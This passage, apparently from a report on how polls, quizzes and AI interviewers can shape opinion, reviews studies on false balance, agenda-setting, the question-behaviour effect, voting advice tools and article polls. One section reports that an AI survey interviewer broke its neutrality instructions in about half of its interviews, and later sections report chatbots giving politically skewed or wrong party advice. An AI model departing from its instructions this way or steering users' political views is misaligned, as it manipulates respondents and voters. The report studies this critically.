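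It is also hard to remove by adding voices to the stronger side. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 students at German universities a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. The panel had either three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, or five advocates and one opponent. In all three experiments the discussion lowered support for the vaccine, and they found no reliable sign that the five-to-one panel reduced the damage, even when every guest spoke.

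A short text explaining false balance, which some students read before the discussion, worked better. It protected their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments that tested it, but their general attitude in only one. The effects were small, and Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes, not whether students saw the matter as an open question. By analogy, a publisher would gain little from listing four accurate answers beside one false one, and might do better to state the evidence above the poll.

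Automatic polls can also repeat false balance from the articles they accompany. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review from 2026, describes how balanced coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine gave the misleading impression that scientists were divided over whether it caused autism. It identifies the same fault in coverage of a September 2025 announcement, when media presented the American president's warnings about paracetamol and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. Such an article would supply two ready-made answers for a machine-generated poll. The poll would probably omit any expert's explanation of the evidence, because it would be too long for an answer option.

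### How coverage changes which problems seem important

A poll's topic may matter as well as its answers. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which problems people consider important. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested it in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* by secretly editing television news. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, filled in a questionnaire, then watched what they thought was the previous evening's news on each of four days. They filled in a second questionnaire a day after the last broadcast.

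In the first experiment, 13 people saw newscasts with added stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 saw newscasts with no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight problems in the first group and did not move in the second. In the second experiment, each of three groups saw extra coverage of a different problem. Defence rose from sixth to fourth in one group, and pollution rose from fifth to second in another. Extra coverage of inflation had no effect, probably because people already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 on average. The groups were so small that the exact changes in rank mean little, but both defence and pollution rose after extra coverage.

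Iyengar and colleagues also found that viewers gave more weight to the problems in the news when judging the president's performance. If a local site ran polls on the council's competence every week, residents might come to judge councillors more by competence than by, say, the quality of the schools. This is only an analogy, and the viewers watched 15 to 21 minutes of stories about a given problem over several days, while a poll takes seconds to read.

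In the first experiment, both groups answered questions about the importance of defence on the first day, but the group that saw no stories about defence did not rate it as more important afterwards. Being asked once, among questions on seven other problems, was apparently not enough to make defence seem more important. A single poll beside an article stands out more than one item in a long questionnaire, and a series of polls might have a cumulative effect, but no one in New Haven tested either possibility.

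### Asking about matters that are already settled

One objection is that pollsters have to ask about settled matters, because otherwise nobody would know how many people hold false beliefs or whether efforts to correct them work. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that about 97 per cent of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but that in surveys the public puts the figure at around 57 to 67 per cent. Researchers could discover that gap only by asking people about a matter that scientists regard as settled.

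The objection is sound and rules out a blanket ban on such questions, but it does not justify asking them everywhere. In a research survey, interviewers might ask about 1,000 randomly chosen people "Do you think vaccines cause autism?" among other questions about health. The respondents do not see one another's answers. The researchers want to know how common the false belief is, and they can describe it as false when they publish the result. They can also give respondents the correct information at the end of the interview, when it can no longer affect the answers.

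When the same question appears beside an article, every reader sees it. Anyone may vote, so the result cannot show how common the belief is, which is the usual defence for asking. If the poll has only "Yes" and "No" buttons and no note on the evidence, it presents a false claim and a well-supported one as opinions of equal standing. As with a push poll, any harm grows with the number of people reached. If the question does make the matter seem less settled, a poll seen by 500,000 readers will mislead far more people than a survey of 1,000.

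The research item may overstate how many people believe in a link between vaccines and autism, because respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. A version that mentions both possibilities would be safer. A question about whether people see the matter as open, such as whether scientists still disagree about it, could itself suggest a dispute, so researchers should put it to a limited sample and explain the evidence afterwards.

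Deciding which matters are settled takes judgement, and publishers can mistake an open question for a settled one, or the reverse. A site that refused to run polls on anything officials had declared settled might suppress reasonable doubts about, for example, the council's account of the road damage. But a publisher can keep a matter out of a reader poll without declaring it closed. It can report what the engineers found and why some residents doubt it, then ask readers what the council should repair first. If it needs to know how many readers misunderstand the cause of the damage, it can survey a random sample of subscribers.

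## How answering questions can change the person who answers

A survey of a random sample reaches far fewer people than a poll beside an article, but working out an answer, or being asked to explain it, could still change what participants later do or think. Psychologists have studied the effect on behaviour since at least 1980. Experiments on political opinion are rarer, and some of the newest use AI interviewers.

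### Questions about intentions

Asking people about a behaviour, usually whether they intend to do it, can change that behaviour. This is called the question-behaviour effect. *Asking Questions Can Change Choice Behavior* (Fitzsimons and Williams, 2000) describes a classic 1980 study in which Sherman asked 46 people whether they would volunteer for three hours with the American Cancer Society. About 48 per cent said they would. When a real request came later, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. People overestimated how likely they were to volunteer, but the question still seems to have made them more likely to do it.

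In 1993 Morwitz and colleagues reported a much larger study of more than 40,000 consumers. They asked some of the consumers when someone in their household would next buy a new car. Over the next six months, 3.3 per cent of those asked bought a car, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. The question raised sales by more than a third, but because so few people buy a car in any six months, the effect is only about 0.05 SD. Sherman's result, from fewer than 100 people, is about 0.7 SD.

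A question about buying a car can affect which brand people choose without recommending one. After such a question, Saab owners became more likely to buy another Saab, while people without a car became more likely to choose a big-selling brand such as Ford. Fitzsimons and Williams explain that the question seems to make existing attitudes come to mind more easily. In a test with candy bars, people asked about buying one chose the most memorable brand more often if they liked it and less often if they did not. Fitzsimons and Williams found the effect even when a second task took up people's attention, and concluded that it is mainly automatic.

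### Average effects and publication bias

In their meta-analysis, *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, Wood, Conner and Miles (2016) averaged the results of 116 published tests and found an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. They found little support for any of four leading explanations, including the idea that questions make attitudes easier to recall, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

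*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found a much smaller average effect. It included only randomised trials with health-related outcomes, such as vaccination and drinking.

| Studies combined | Number | Average effect, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests of intention and prediction questions (Wood and colleagues) | 116 | 0.24 |
| Health trials (Miles and colleagues) | 43 | 0.06 |
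| Health trials without a preregistered plan | 37 | 0.09 |
| Health trials with a preregistered plan | 6 | −0.02 |

If half of a group would get vaccinated anyway, an effect of 0.24 SD would raise the vaccination rate by about 12 percentage points, and an effect of 0.06 SD would raise it by about three.

Even the smaller average may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish studies that find an effect and leave out those that do not. Suppose a question has no effect, and researchers test it in 200 studies with 50 people in each of two groups. By chance, about five studies will find a statistically significant increase, and the average effect in those five will be about 0.47 SD. If journals publish only those five, a meta-analysis will show a substantial effect even though the true effect is zero.

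Miles and colleagues found signs of this bias. The largest average effect they report for any behaviour, 0.50 SD for flossing, comes from two studies with 157 people in total. Preregistration makes it harder to hide a failed study or switch to a more flattering outcome, because researchers publish their plan before they see the results. The six preregistered trials covered about 59,000 people and found no effect on average (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.04).

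Those six trials do not settle the matter. One of them, a British trial of cancer screening, supplied two-thirds of the participants and sent its questions with a letter, which some people probably ignored. Miles and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.07 SD in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias, so poor methods may not explain the whole effect. They judge it to be real but small and inconsistent. In *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues likewise note that both the questions and the behaviours vary widely between studies, so an average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular question.

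### Why a change in behaviour is not a change of opinion

Many of these studies concern things people already approve of, such as flossing or giving blood. Someone who believes in flossing but forgets to do it can floss more often after a question reminds them, without changing their opinion. Miles and colleagues counted only behaviour as an outcome, not intention, so their averages cannot show whether the questions changed what people thought.

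The closest political example has the same limitation. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) cites a 1987 study in which registered voters became more likely to vote after answering a question about whether they would. The question may have changed who voted, but this doesn't show that it changed which candidates they preferred.

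Suppose a survey asks residents whether they intend to speak at the council meeting on the road tax. If the question prompts more opponents than supporters to attend, councillors will face a more hostile audience and may conclude that the town has turned against the tax, although nobody has changed their mind.

Questions that have only a weak effect on behaviour could still have a stronger effect on opinion. Getting vaccinated takes time and effort, while a person with mixed feelings about a tax can change their view without either. Only experiments that measure opinions can show whether questions change them.

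### An experiment with an AI interviewer

Austin and colleagues ran such an experiment in December 2024 with 2,243 American adults from an online panel. They asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally "if certain requirements are met", and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. Both questions had seven answer options.

One of the five groups answered only these fixed-choice questions. A second group also got a standard "why?" question after each one. Two more groups got an AI interview with each question, one group before it and the other after it. The last group got only the AI interviews.

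After questions about personality and politics, everyone answered the two fixed-choice questions near the end of the survey. Four of the groups had already answered them once, so the researchers could see who in those groups had changed their answer.

Compared with the standard "why?" question, the AI interviewer more than doubled the length of people's replies, adding an average of 70 words on immigration and 57 on tariffs. People also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Tariff supporters were more likely to mention domestic production if the interview came after the fixed-choice question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if it came before.

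### Interviews before the fixed-choice question

People who had the interview first were 0.35 points more supportive of immigration on the seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about 0.18 standard deviations, than the three groups that answered before any follow-up. The interview had no detectable effect on answers about tariffs.

The interview may have persuaded some people to support legal status, or it may have changed how they understood the question. The statement about immigration depended on "certain requirements", and the interviewer often asked people which requirements they had in mind. Someone who had just listed a clean criminal record and a steady job might agree with a statement they would otherwise have read as an amnesty for everyone. The tariff question contained no such condition, which may be why the interview did not change answers to it. The second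 explanation is an inference, as Austin and colleagues did not test what people thought the question meant.

The survey's wording also differed slightly between groups. After the interview, people were asked to summarise their thoughts now that they had "thought it through". The other groups did not see this introduction, which may have encouraged answers that sounded considered.

The tariff result is also less certain because many people did not finish that interview. In the group that was interviewed first, only 84 per cent completed both issues, compared with 97 per cent in the group that had no follow-up questions. Austin and colleagues blame a "next" button that appeared too early. If impatient people were more likely to press it, those who remained were not fully comparable with the other groups.

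### Interviews after the fixed-choice question

When the interview came after the fixed-choice question, more people gave a different answer at the end of the survey. The table shows the differences from the group that had no follow-up, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The lower rows show how much more extreme people's answers became. The middle option scores 0 and the two end options score 3, so someone who moves from "somewhat agree" to "agree" becomes one point more extreme.

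| | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Share who changed their answer, after a "why?" question | +6 points (2 to 11) | +3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Share who changed their answer, after an AI interview | +13 points (9 to 18) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Extremity, after a "why?" question | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Extremity, after an AI interview | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

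The last interval is lopsided, and its lower end is probably a misprint for 0.002. If so, the tariff result only just excludes zero.

The effects on extremity are very small. An increase of 0.064 would result if about six in every hundred people moved one step further from the middle and nobody else changed. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary of the experiment, nevertheless states that the interview "actively shaped the opinions it was measuring". The evidence shows only that answers changed. There was no follow-up the next day. Even the longest version of the survey took a median of 14.5 minutes, so people gave their second answer only minutes after the interview, while their reasons were still fresh in their minds.

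People may also have used the second answer to correct the first. Someone who clicks "somewhat agree" and then spends five minutes listing reasons to agree may realise that "agree" fits better. The later answer would then be more accurate, and the interview would have revealed the person's opinion without changing it.

### Whether the AI was the cause

On immigration, the standard "why?" question, which did not involve AI, made answers almost as extreme as the AI interview did. The two estimates differ by only 0.007 points. Only the interval for the interview excludes zero, but this is not evidence that the two effects differ. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the AI made people more extreme than explaining their answers would have.

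The AI interview raised the share of people who changed their answers by 7 points more than the "why?" question did on immigration, and by 5 points more on tariffs. The immigration gap is probably too large to be due to chance. But the interview also had more questions, took longer and produced more than twice as many words. To find out whether the AI itself mattered, researchers would have to compare it with a human interviewer or with a fixed series of questions of about the same length.

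Austin and colleagues also checked whether the effects were concentrated among particular kinds of people, such as extroverts or people who knew a lot about politics. They made 588 comparisons, and 22 had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about 29, so there is no sign that any one group accounted for the results.

### How often the interviewer broke its instructions

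The instructions banned leading questions and told the AI to ask at most three follow-up questions, one at a time. Austin and colleagues checked the transcripts with a language model and reviewed samples of its work themselves. The AI broke the instructions in some way in about half of the interviews.

In more than 95 per cent of these cases, the interviewer had asked two questions at once. Just over 60 per cent of people asked a double question answered both parts. The model also labelled the interviewer as correcting people in about 6 per cent of interviews and pushing back against their views in about 5 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because many of the cases counted as pushback were requests for examples or more detail.

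An interviewer can influence which considerations people think about without asking a leading question. In a transcript that Austin and colleagues published, a participant said that tariffs should fall on luxuries and not on essentials such as food. The interviewer asked why, then added a neutral question about the effect on the economy and consumers, a subject the participant had not raised. Austin and colleagues treat double questions like this as a mistake of form that doesn't necessarily bias anyone. They did not report how often the second question introduced a new subject.

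Some of the AI's instructions invited influence. It was told to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, and to ask those who chose the middle option which way they leaned. A resident with no view on the road tax may well form one to answer that question. Austin and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this. Among people who chose the middle option on tariffs, those who had an AI interview were less likely than those asked only "why?" to say they didn't know enough. The interview may have drawn out opinions these people already had, or helped them form new ones.

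Four participants complained that the AI interviewer was biased. One, who strongly opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay, thought it wanted them to break the law, because it kept asking whether there should be any exceptions. In another interview, it asked a supporter whether there were any circumstances in which they would not support the policy. Austin and colleagues found no sign of bias in the four interviews. But treating both sides the same could still shift the average answer if opponents changed their answers more often than supporters did.

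### Giving reasons without an interviewer

If giving reasons changes opinions, the effect should also appear without an AI. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, tested this with more than 4,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each person answered questions on four of six issues, including the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage and transgender rights. Half of them first wrote down as many reasons as possible for their view. They spent a median of 69 seconds before answering, compared with 6 seconds for the others.

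Blumenau's experiment compares two theories of what reasons do. In the first, which includes Zaller's, people form an opinion by averaging the reasons that come to mind. If each answer is an average of reasons drawn at random, then:

variance of answers = variance of single reasons ÷ number of reasons

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a person who thinks of four reasons instead of one should give answers that vary half as much from one occasion to the next. Writing down reasons should therefore make answers more stable and, on average, less extreme. In the second theory, people react first and then look for reasons to justify the reaction. Writing down reasons should then change their answers little, or make them slightly more extreme as people collect support for what they already feel.

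About 2,500 people answered again four or five months later. Those who had given reasons were no more consistent than the others. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.007 higher, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.049. Giving reasons did not make people disagree with one another more or less on average, in either the first sample or a fresh one. It also did not move them left or right on average. Smaller differences appeared on individual issues, in both directions.

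These results fit the second theory better, but Blumenau points out that they do not rule out the first. People may average their reasons but think of the same ones each time, in which case asking for more reasons would add little. In an earlier experiment by Zaller and Feldman, making some people stop and think before answering also did not make their answers more stable, but only 357 people took part in both waves.

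Blumenau found no average effect on extremity, while Austin and colleagues found a small one. The difference may come from when participants gave their reasons. Blumenau's participants wrote their reasons before choosing an answer. In Austin and colleagues' American experiment, answers became more extreme among people who had to explain an answer they had already chosen. Someone who has committed to "agree" has a position to defend and is likely to look for reasons that support it.

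The two sets of results are also closer than they look. The American effect of 0.064 would be about 0.04 points on Blumenau's five-point scale. The interval for Blumenau's fresh sample (−0.019 to 0.073) could include an effect of that size, although the two experiments measured extremity in different ways. An effect this small would be hard to detect on any single issue and matter little for most people.

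### Newer AI interviews

Survey researchers are already testing AI follow-up questions in ordinary web surveys. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), at NORC, randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked them to expand on their answers and sorted the replies into categories. People wrote the research questions, but the chatbots chose the follow-ups. If explaining an answer can change it, a follow-up in the middle of a questionnaire could affect later answers.

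In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used longer interviews, in which an AI interviewed people in Germany about migration for roughly ten minutes by voice or text chat. Participants then filled in a standard survey on the same subject. Of the 1,039 people who began, 571 remained in the analysis. Some had dropped out, especially from the voice interviews, and the researchers could not match about a quarter of the interviews with a survey.

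Those who finished rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and fewer than 1 per cent reported offensive or inappropriate behaviour. But people can be influenced by an interviewer's questions even if they think it is impartial. Everyone was interviewed before taking the survey, so the study had no comparison group to show how the interview affected their answers. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that people filled in the survey "in a primed state", and recommend that future studies randomise the order.

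The transcripts show what people had been thinking about just before the survey. Among supporters of Die Linke, a left-wing party, 12 per cent of statements about migration were about humanitarian matters, compared with 1 per cent among supporters of the anti-immigration AfD. An open interview seems to lead people to rehearse mostly the considerations their own side already favours. This could make their existing views firmer, which would fit the small increase in extremity in the American experiment. The German study did not test this.

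The choice of model can also change an interview. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions with GPT-5, it asked too many follow-up questions and failed to keep the conversation focused, so they went back to the older GPT-4o. An interviewer that behaves neutrally in testing may therefore need retesting whenever the software changes.

### Persuading by asking and by arguing

Readers can recognize an argument as an attempt to persuade and allow for the writer's motives, but a question may not put them on their guard. Williams and colleagues tested this by asking students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty food, over the next week. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a note below it naming a sponsor, either a professional medical or dental association or an invented trade group with something to sell. A week later, the students reported what they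 had done.

| Question the students saw | Times they flossed | Times they ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| None on this behaviour | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question with no sponsor | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a professional association | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from a trade group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

The question increased flossing and reduced how much fatty food students ate the most when no sponsor was named. With the trade group's name below the question, the effect on fatty food was no longer statistically significant, and students reported flossing much less than those who had not been asked about it. In a separate test, students rated the persuasive intent of the trade groups' questions at 5.89 out of 7, compared with 2.43 for the question alone.

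The size of these effects is hard to believe, particularly as preregistered trials have found no effect on average. The students also reported their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated to please the researchers or to defy the trade group. The pattern of the results is more plausible than their size, though it may not hold for political questions written by software. If it does, a campaign could influence people more easily with an AI interviewer that seems curious than with an open argument, but might lose that advantage if people learned who was behind the interviewer.

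Questions also have a weakness that arguments do not, because they leave people to find objections themselves. Someone who cannot think of one may become more confident. In one transcript from Austin and colleagues, the AI asked a supporter of tariffs whether tariffs might have any downsides, and the person replied that the benefits outweighed them. If the AI had argued against tariffs instead, it would have named a downside, such as higher prices, and the supporter would have had to consider it.

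Austin and colleagues had no group in which the AI argued for or against a policy, and Williams and colleagues compared questions only with other questions, so neither experiment can show whether asking persuades people more than arguing. A fair comparison would have the same AI present the same point to one group as a question and to another as a statement. The question would need careful wording, because one like "Have you considered that tariffs raise prices?" already makes the argument.

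## What quizzes and displayed results tell people

After people answer a quiz or poll, the software often shows them a result, such as a score, the party that best matches their views, the "correct" answer or the votes of other readers. Each can influence people differently, even if the questions were neutral. Readers are likely to take a match as personal advice, a correct answer as fact and a vote count as information about what other people think.

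The best-studied political quizzes are voting advice tools, which compare a person's opinions with those of parties and rank the parties by how closely they match. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) report in *Voting Advice Applications* that people used Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool, about 26 million times before the 2025 federal election. More than 80 countries have had at least one such tool.

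### How a tool computes a match

Wahl-O-Mat had 38 statements in 2025. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* that a team including political scientists, statisticians and young voters chooses the statements, and each party replies that it agrees, disagrees or is neutral. Users then respond to the same statements and can give double weight to the ones they care about most.

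In its simplest form, the calculation is:

match = statements on which the person and the party give the same answer ÷ all statements

Suppose a resident uses such a tool before a town council election with two parties and four statements.

| Statement | Resident | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise property tax by 2 per cent to repair the roads | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Open the library on Sundays | Agree | Agree | Agree |
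| Ban lorries from the high street | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Charge for parking at weekends | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

Party A matches the resident on three statements out of four (75 per cent) and Party B on two (50 per cent). If the quiz has "Sell the old market hall", which the resident and Party B support and Party A opposes, in place of the parking statement, Party A falls to 50 per cent and Party B rises to 75 per cent. The ranking reverses, although neither the resident nor the parties have changed any position. If the resident then gives the tax double weight, the parties tie at three out of five.

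### Which statements, and in what words

A real tool has more statements, so replacing one usually matters less, but someone still has to choose them all. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) measured how much this choice matters. They asked 1,000 randomly chosen Belgians to respond to 50 statements prepared for a 2007 voting tool. They then simulated 500,000 versions of the tool, each with 36 of the 50 statements drawn at random, and recorded which party came first for each person.

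The Christian Democrats and their allies came first for as few as 5 per cent of people in some versions of the quiz and as many as 32 per cent in others. The share for the Liberals and their allies ranged from 0.3 to 23 per cent. These are the extremes of half a million draws. But the Christian Democrats' share averaged 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so about 95 per cent of versions put it between 8 and 24 per cent, which is still a threefold difference.

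Political scientists from four universities had balanced the 50 statements in the pool by subject and direction, and had tested them on students. The pool as a whole still favoured the Socialists and their allies, who came first for 39 per cent of people on average but won 16 per cent of the vote in 2007. Some of that gap is expected, because people vote for reasons other than policy. Differences between actual tools are harder to explain this way. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison of two leading Dutch tools in 2006, in which only 43 per cent of people who used both got the same advice.

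If a language model wrote a new set of statements for each user, a quiz could match two people with identical opinions to different parties. This is an inference from the Belgian simulation, in which people wrote all the statements.

Wording affects the match too. In Dutch experiments with voting tools, the gap between "forbid" and "allow" that Holleman described also appeared on about one question in three. Putting a statement under a different heading, such as "immigration" instead of "integration", changed people's answers on about one statement in eight.

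A resident with no strong view about lorries might reject whichever proposal the tool presented. The tool would then match the resident with Party B if it had asked about banning lorries, and with Party A if it had asked about allowing them.

### Whether a match changes votes

Researchers have long disagreed about whether voting tools affect elections. In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants. They report odds ratios for turnout and vote choice. An odds ratio for turnout is the odds that a user votes divided by the odds that a non-user does, so 1 means no difference. The table gives 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

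| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in the election | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing party | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 70 per cent of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 implies that 81 per cent of users do, while 1.24 implies 74 per cent. Most of the studies were observational, comparing people who had chosen to use a tool with people who had not. The users tend to be more interested in politics and would probably have voted more often anyway. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing whom to encourage to use a tool. Their average effects are small enough to be due to chance, but there were only five experimental estimates for each outcome, and the interval for turnout is wide enough to include a substantial effect.

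Counting how many people change party is also a poor test of influence. One person may switch because the tool matched them with another party, while another who was about to switch may stay with their usual party because the tool ranked it first. Both followed the tool's advice, but the number of people who switched is the same as it would have been without the tool.

In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues recorded the advice itself. Before the 2024 British general election, they randomly assigned about half of 3,350 people to a tool that asked 25 policy questions and ranked the parties. The rest answered the same questions but never saw a ranking. This design separates the effect of seeing a match from the effect of answering the questions, which few studies of quizzes do. The table shows how people's views of their top-ranked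 party differed between the two groups.

| Measure | Straight after | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the party seems on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share intending to vote for it, or who did | +3.7 points | +3 points | +1.6 points |

The final figure for votes could be due to chance. But among people who had been undecided, the match raised the share who voted for the top-ranked party by 6.7 points. It had no detectable effect on turnout. Its effect on the likelihood of ever voting for the party shrank from 0.16 to 0.06 standard deviations in less than two weeks. The remaining effect is good evidence that opinions changed, since it appeared in separate surveys well after people had left the tool.

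Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, ran a larger experiment with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European Parliament election. Inviting people to use a tool that ranks parties for them had no detectable effect on turnout, party switching or political knowledge, although only about 40 per cent of those invited used it. In a second analysis, they compared parties that narrowly came first in a user's ranking with parties that narrowly missed first place. Coming first raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points.

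Frese and colleagues conclude that the tool helped people make better-informed choices, but their own comparison gives some reason to doubt this. A party that comes first by one percentage point is hardly closer to the user than the runner-up, so the extra votes seem to come from its place at the top of the list, and different statements could have put the runner-up first. However, they also found that the effect was larger when the top two parties were ideologically different, and that no political camp gained overall. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) likewise found no sign that a Swiss tool helped any particular party. A tool with slanted statements might do so, because it would mostly influence voters in one direction, but neither study tested this.

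### When a chatbot gives the advice

A chatbot can discuss the statements as well as present them. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, 2025) built one with GPT-4o and tried it on 331 people in Germany in the week before the 2024 European election. It first invited open questions. It then presented ten statements on topics the user had picked, explained how the chosen parties compared, and ranked those parties. Only 39 per cent of users responded to all ten statements. Most users felt they understood politics better afterwards, but the study had no comparison group.

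Feeling better informed is weak evidence of learning. Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, found that adding a chatbot to a voting tool raised how much people thought they knew but did not change their factual knowledge.

Users may also learn things that are false. Dormuth and colleagues asked Wahl.Chat, an AI tool that draws on party manifestos, where five German parties stood on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. Its answers differed from the parties' own in 25 per cent of cases, and in 5.5 per cent they were the exact opposite. For example, the liberal FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's support for climate-friendly technology that the FDP might disagree. A second tool, WAHLWEISE, differed from the parties in more than half of cases. A single error can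 change a match. If software wrongly recorded that Party B supported the road tax, the two parties in the first version of the town quiz would tie at 75 per cent.

Other voters simply ask a general chatbot which party to choose. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, simulated this with survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and had it name a party. They compared its choice with a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties:

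distance = sum over the three issues of importance × gap between voter and party

The formula picks the party at the smallest distance. Gemini chose the same party for just under 70 per cent of people. For just over half, its choice was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of people, compared with about 19 per cent for the formula. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the FDP. Nobody in the survey saw the advice, so the study does not show whether it would have changed any votes.

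Developers would not have predicted this slant by testing a model's own political answers. When Dormuth and colleagues had GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models give their own responses to the Wahl-O-Mat statements, the models agreed with the Greens 79 per cent of the time on average and with the AfD 28 per cent. The models and task were different, but the contrast suggests that developers need to test a chatbot's recommendations directly.

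*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports a comparison of four chatbots with two established voting tools shortly before a national election. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. International IDEA, an organisation that monitors elections, notes that the authority did not consider the bias deliberate.

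### The votes of other people

Article polls rarely offer a match, but they usually show how others have voted. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people may go along with a majority. In some rounds of Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. They did so much less often when they could write their answers down privately, which suggests that many who went along still saw the lines correctly.

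Policy questions are less clear-cut than the length of a line, so other people's views on them may carry information. In 2014 David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra reported an experiment in which they gave Americans different figures for public support for three policies. People who were told that support was higher became more supportive themselves. Much of the effect seemed to come from learning what experts and people like themselves thought, and there was little sign that people just wanted to be on the winning side. Readers of a local news site may well regard its other readers as people like themselves.

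If a site shows the running total before people vote, early votes can also affect later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this in 2013 on a social news site by randomly giving some new comments a single artificial "up" vote. The next person to see such a comment was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25 per cent higher on average. An artificial "down" vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. These were ratings of comments, so applying the result to policy polls is an inference.

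Disqus shows its results only after a reader has voted, so they can't influence that vote, but they can still affect what the reader thinks or says afterwards. A supporter of the road tax who sees "69 per cent say no" may reconsider, or may keep the same view but stop mentioning it to neighbours, which changes only how public opinion appears.

### Why an article poll is a poor guide to opinion

The majority on the screen may not exist. An article poll has a self-selected sample, which means that people decide for themselves whether to be in it. Even a perfectly neutral question gives a misleading result if one side is keener to vote:

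odds in the poll = odds among all readers × (share of supporters who vote ÷ share of opponents who vote)

Suppose 60 per cent of the site's readers support the road tax, so the odds of support are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 2 per cent of supporters and 6 per cent of opponents vote in the poll, the odds in the poll are 1.5 × 2 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The site then reports 33 per cent support instead of 60 per cent.

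More votes would not make the poll more accurate. With 100,000 readers it collects 1,200 votes for the tax and 2,400 against, and with a million readers, 12,000 and 24,000. The larger poll looks more authoritative but gives the same wrong percentage. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received more than two million replies to its postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won about 61 per cent of the vote. Neither the magazine's mailing lists nor the people who replied were representative.

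A little control over who takes part does not make a sample representative. Zhu and colleagues recruited their chatbot users through a paid research platform and tried to limit imbalances in education and sex. Even so, 23.6 per cent of the users favoured the Greens, who won 11.9 per cent of the German vote that month, and 6.9 per cent favoured the CDU/CSU, which won 30 per cent.

Self-selected answers can still provide some evidence about which kinds of people hold which views. Garzia and colleagues describe research by Thomeczek on the BSW-O-Mat, a voting tool that covers only one German party, the BSW. Its users were far from typical, but the links between their preferences and other characteristics mostly ran in the same direction as in a random sample. Those links tended to look stronger among the tool's users, however, and a news site that reported its totals as public opinion would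 mislead readers.

### Errors learned from knowledge quizzes

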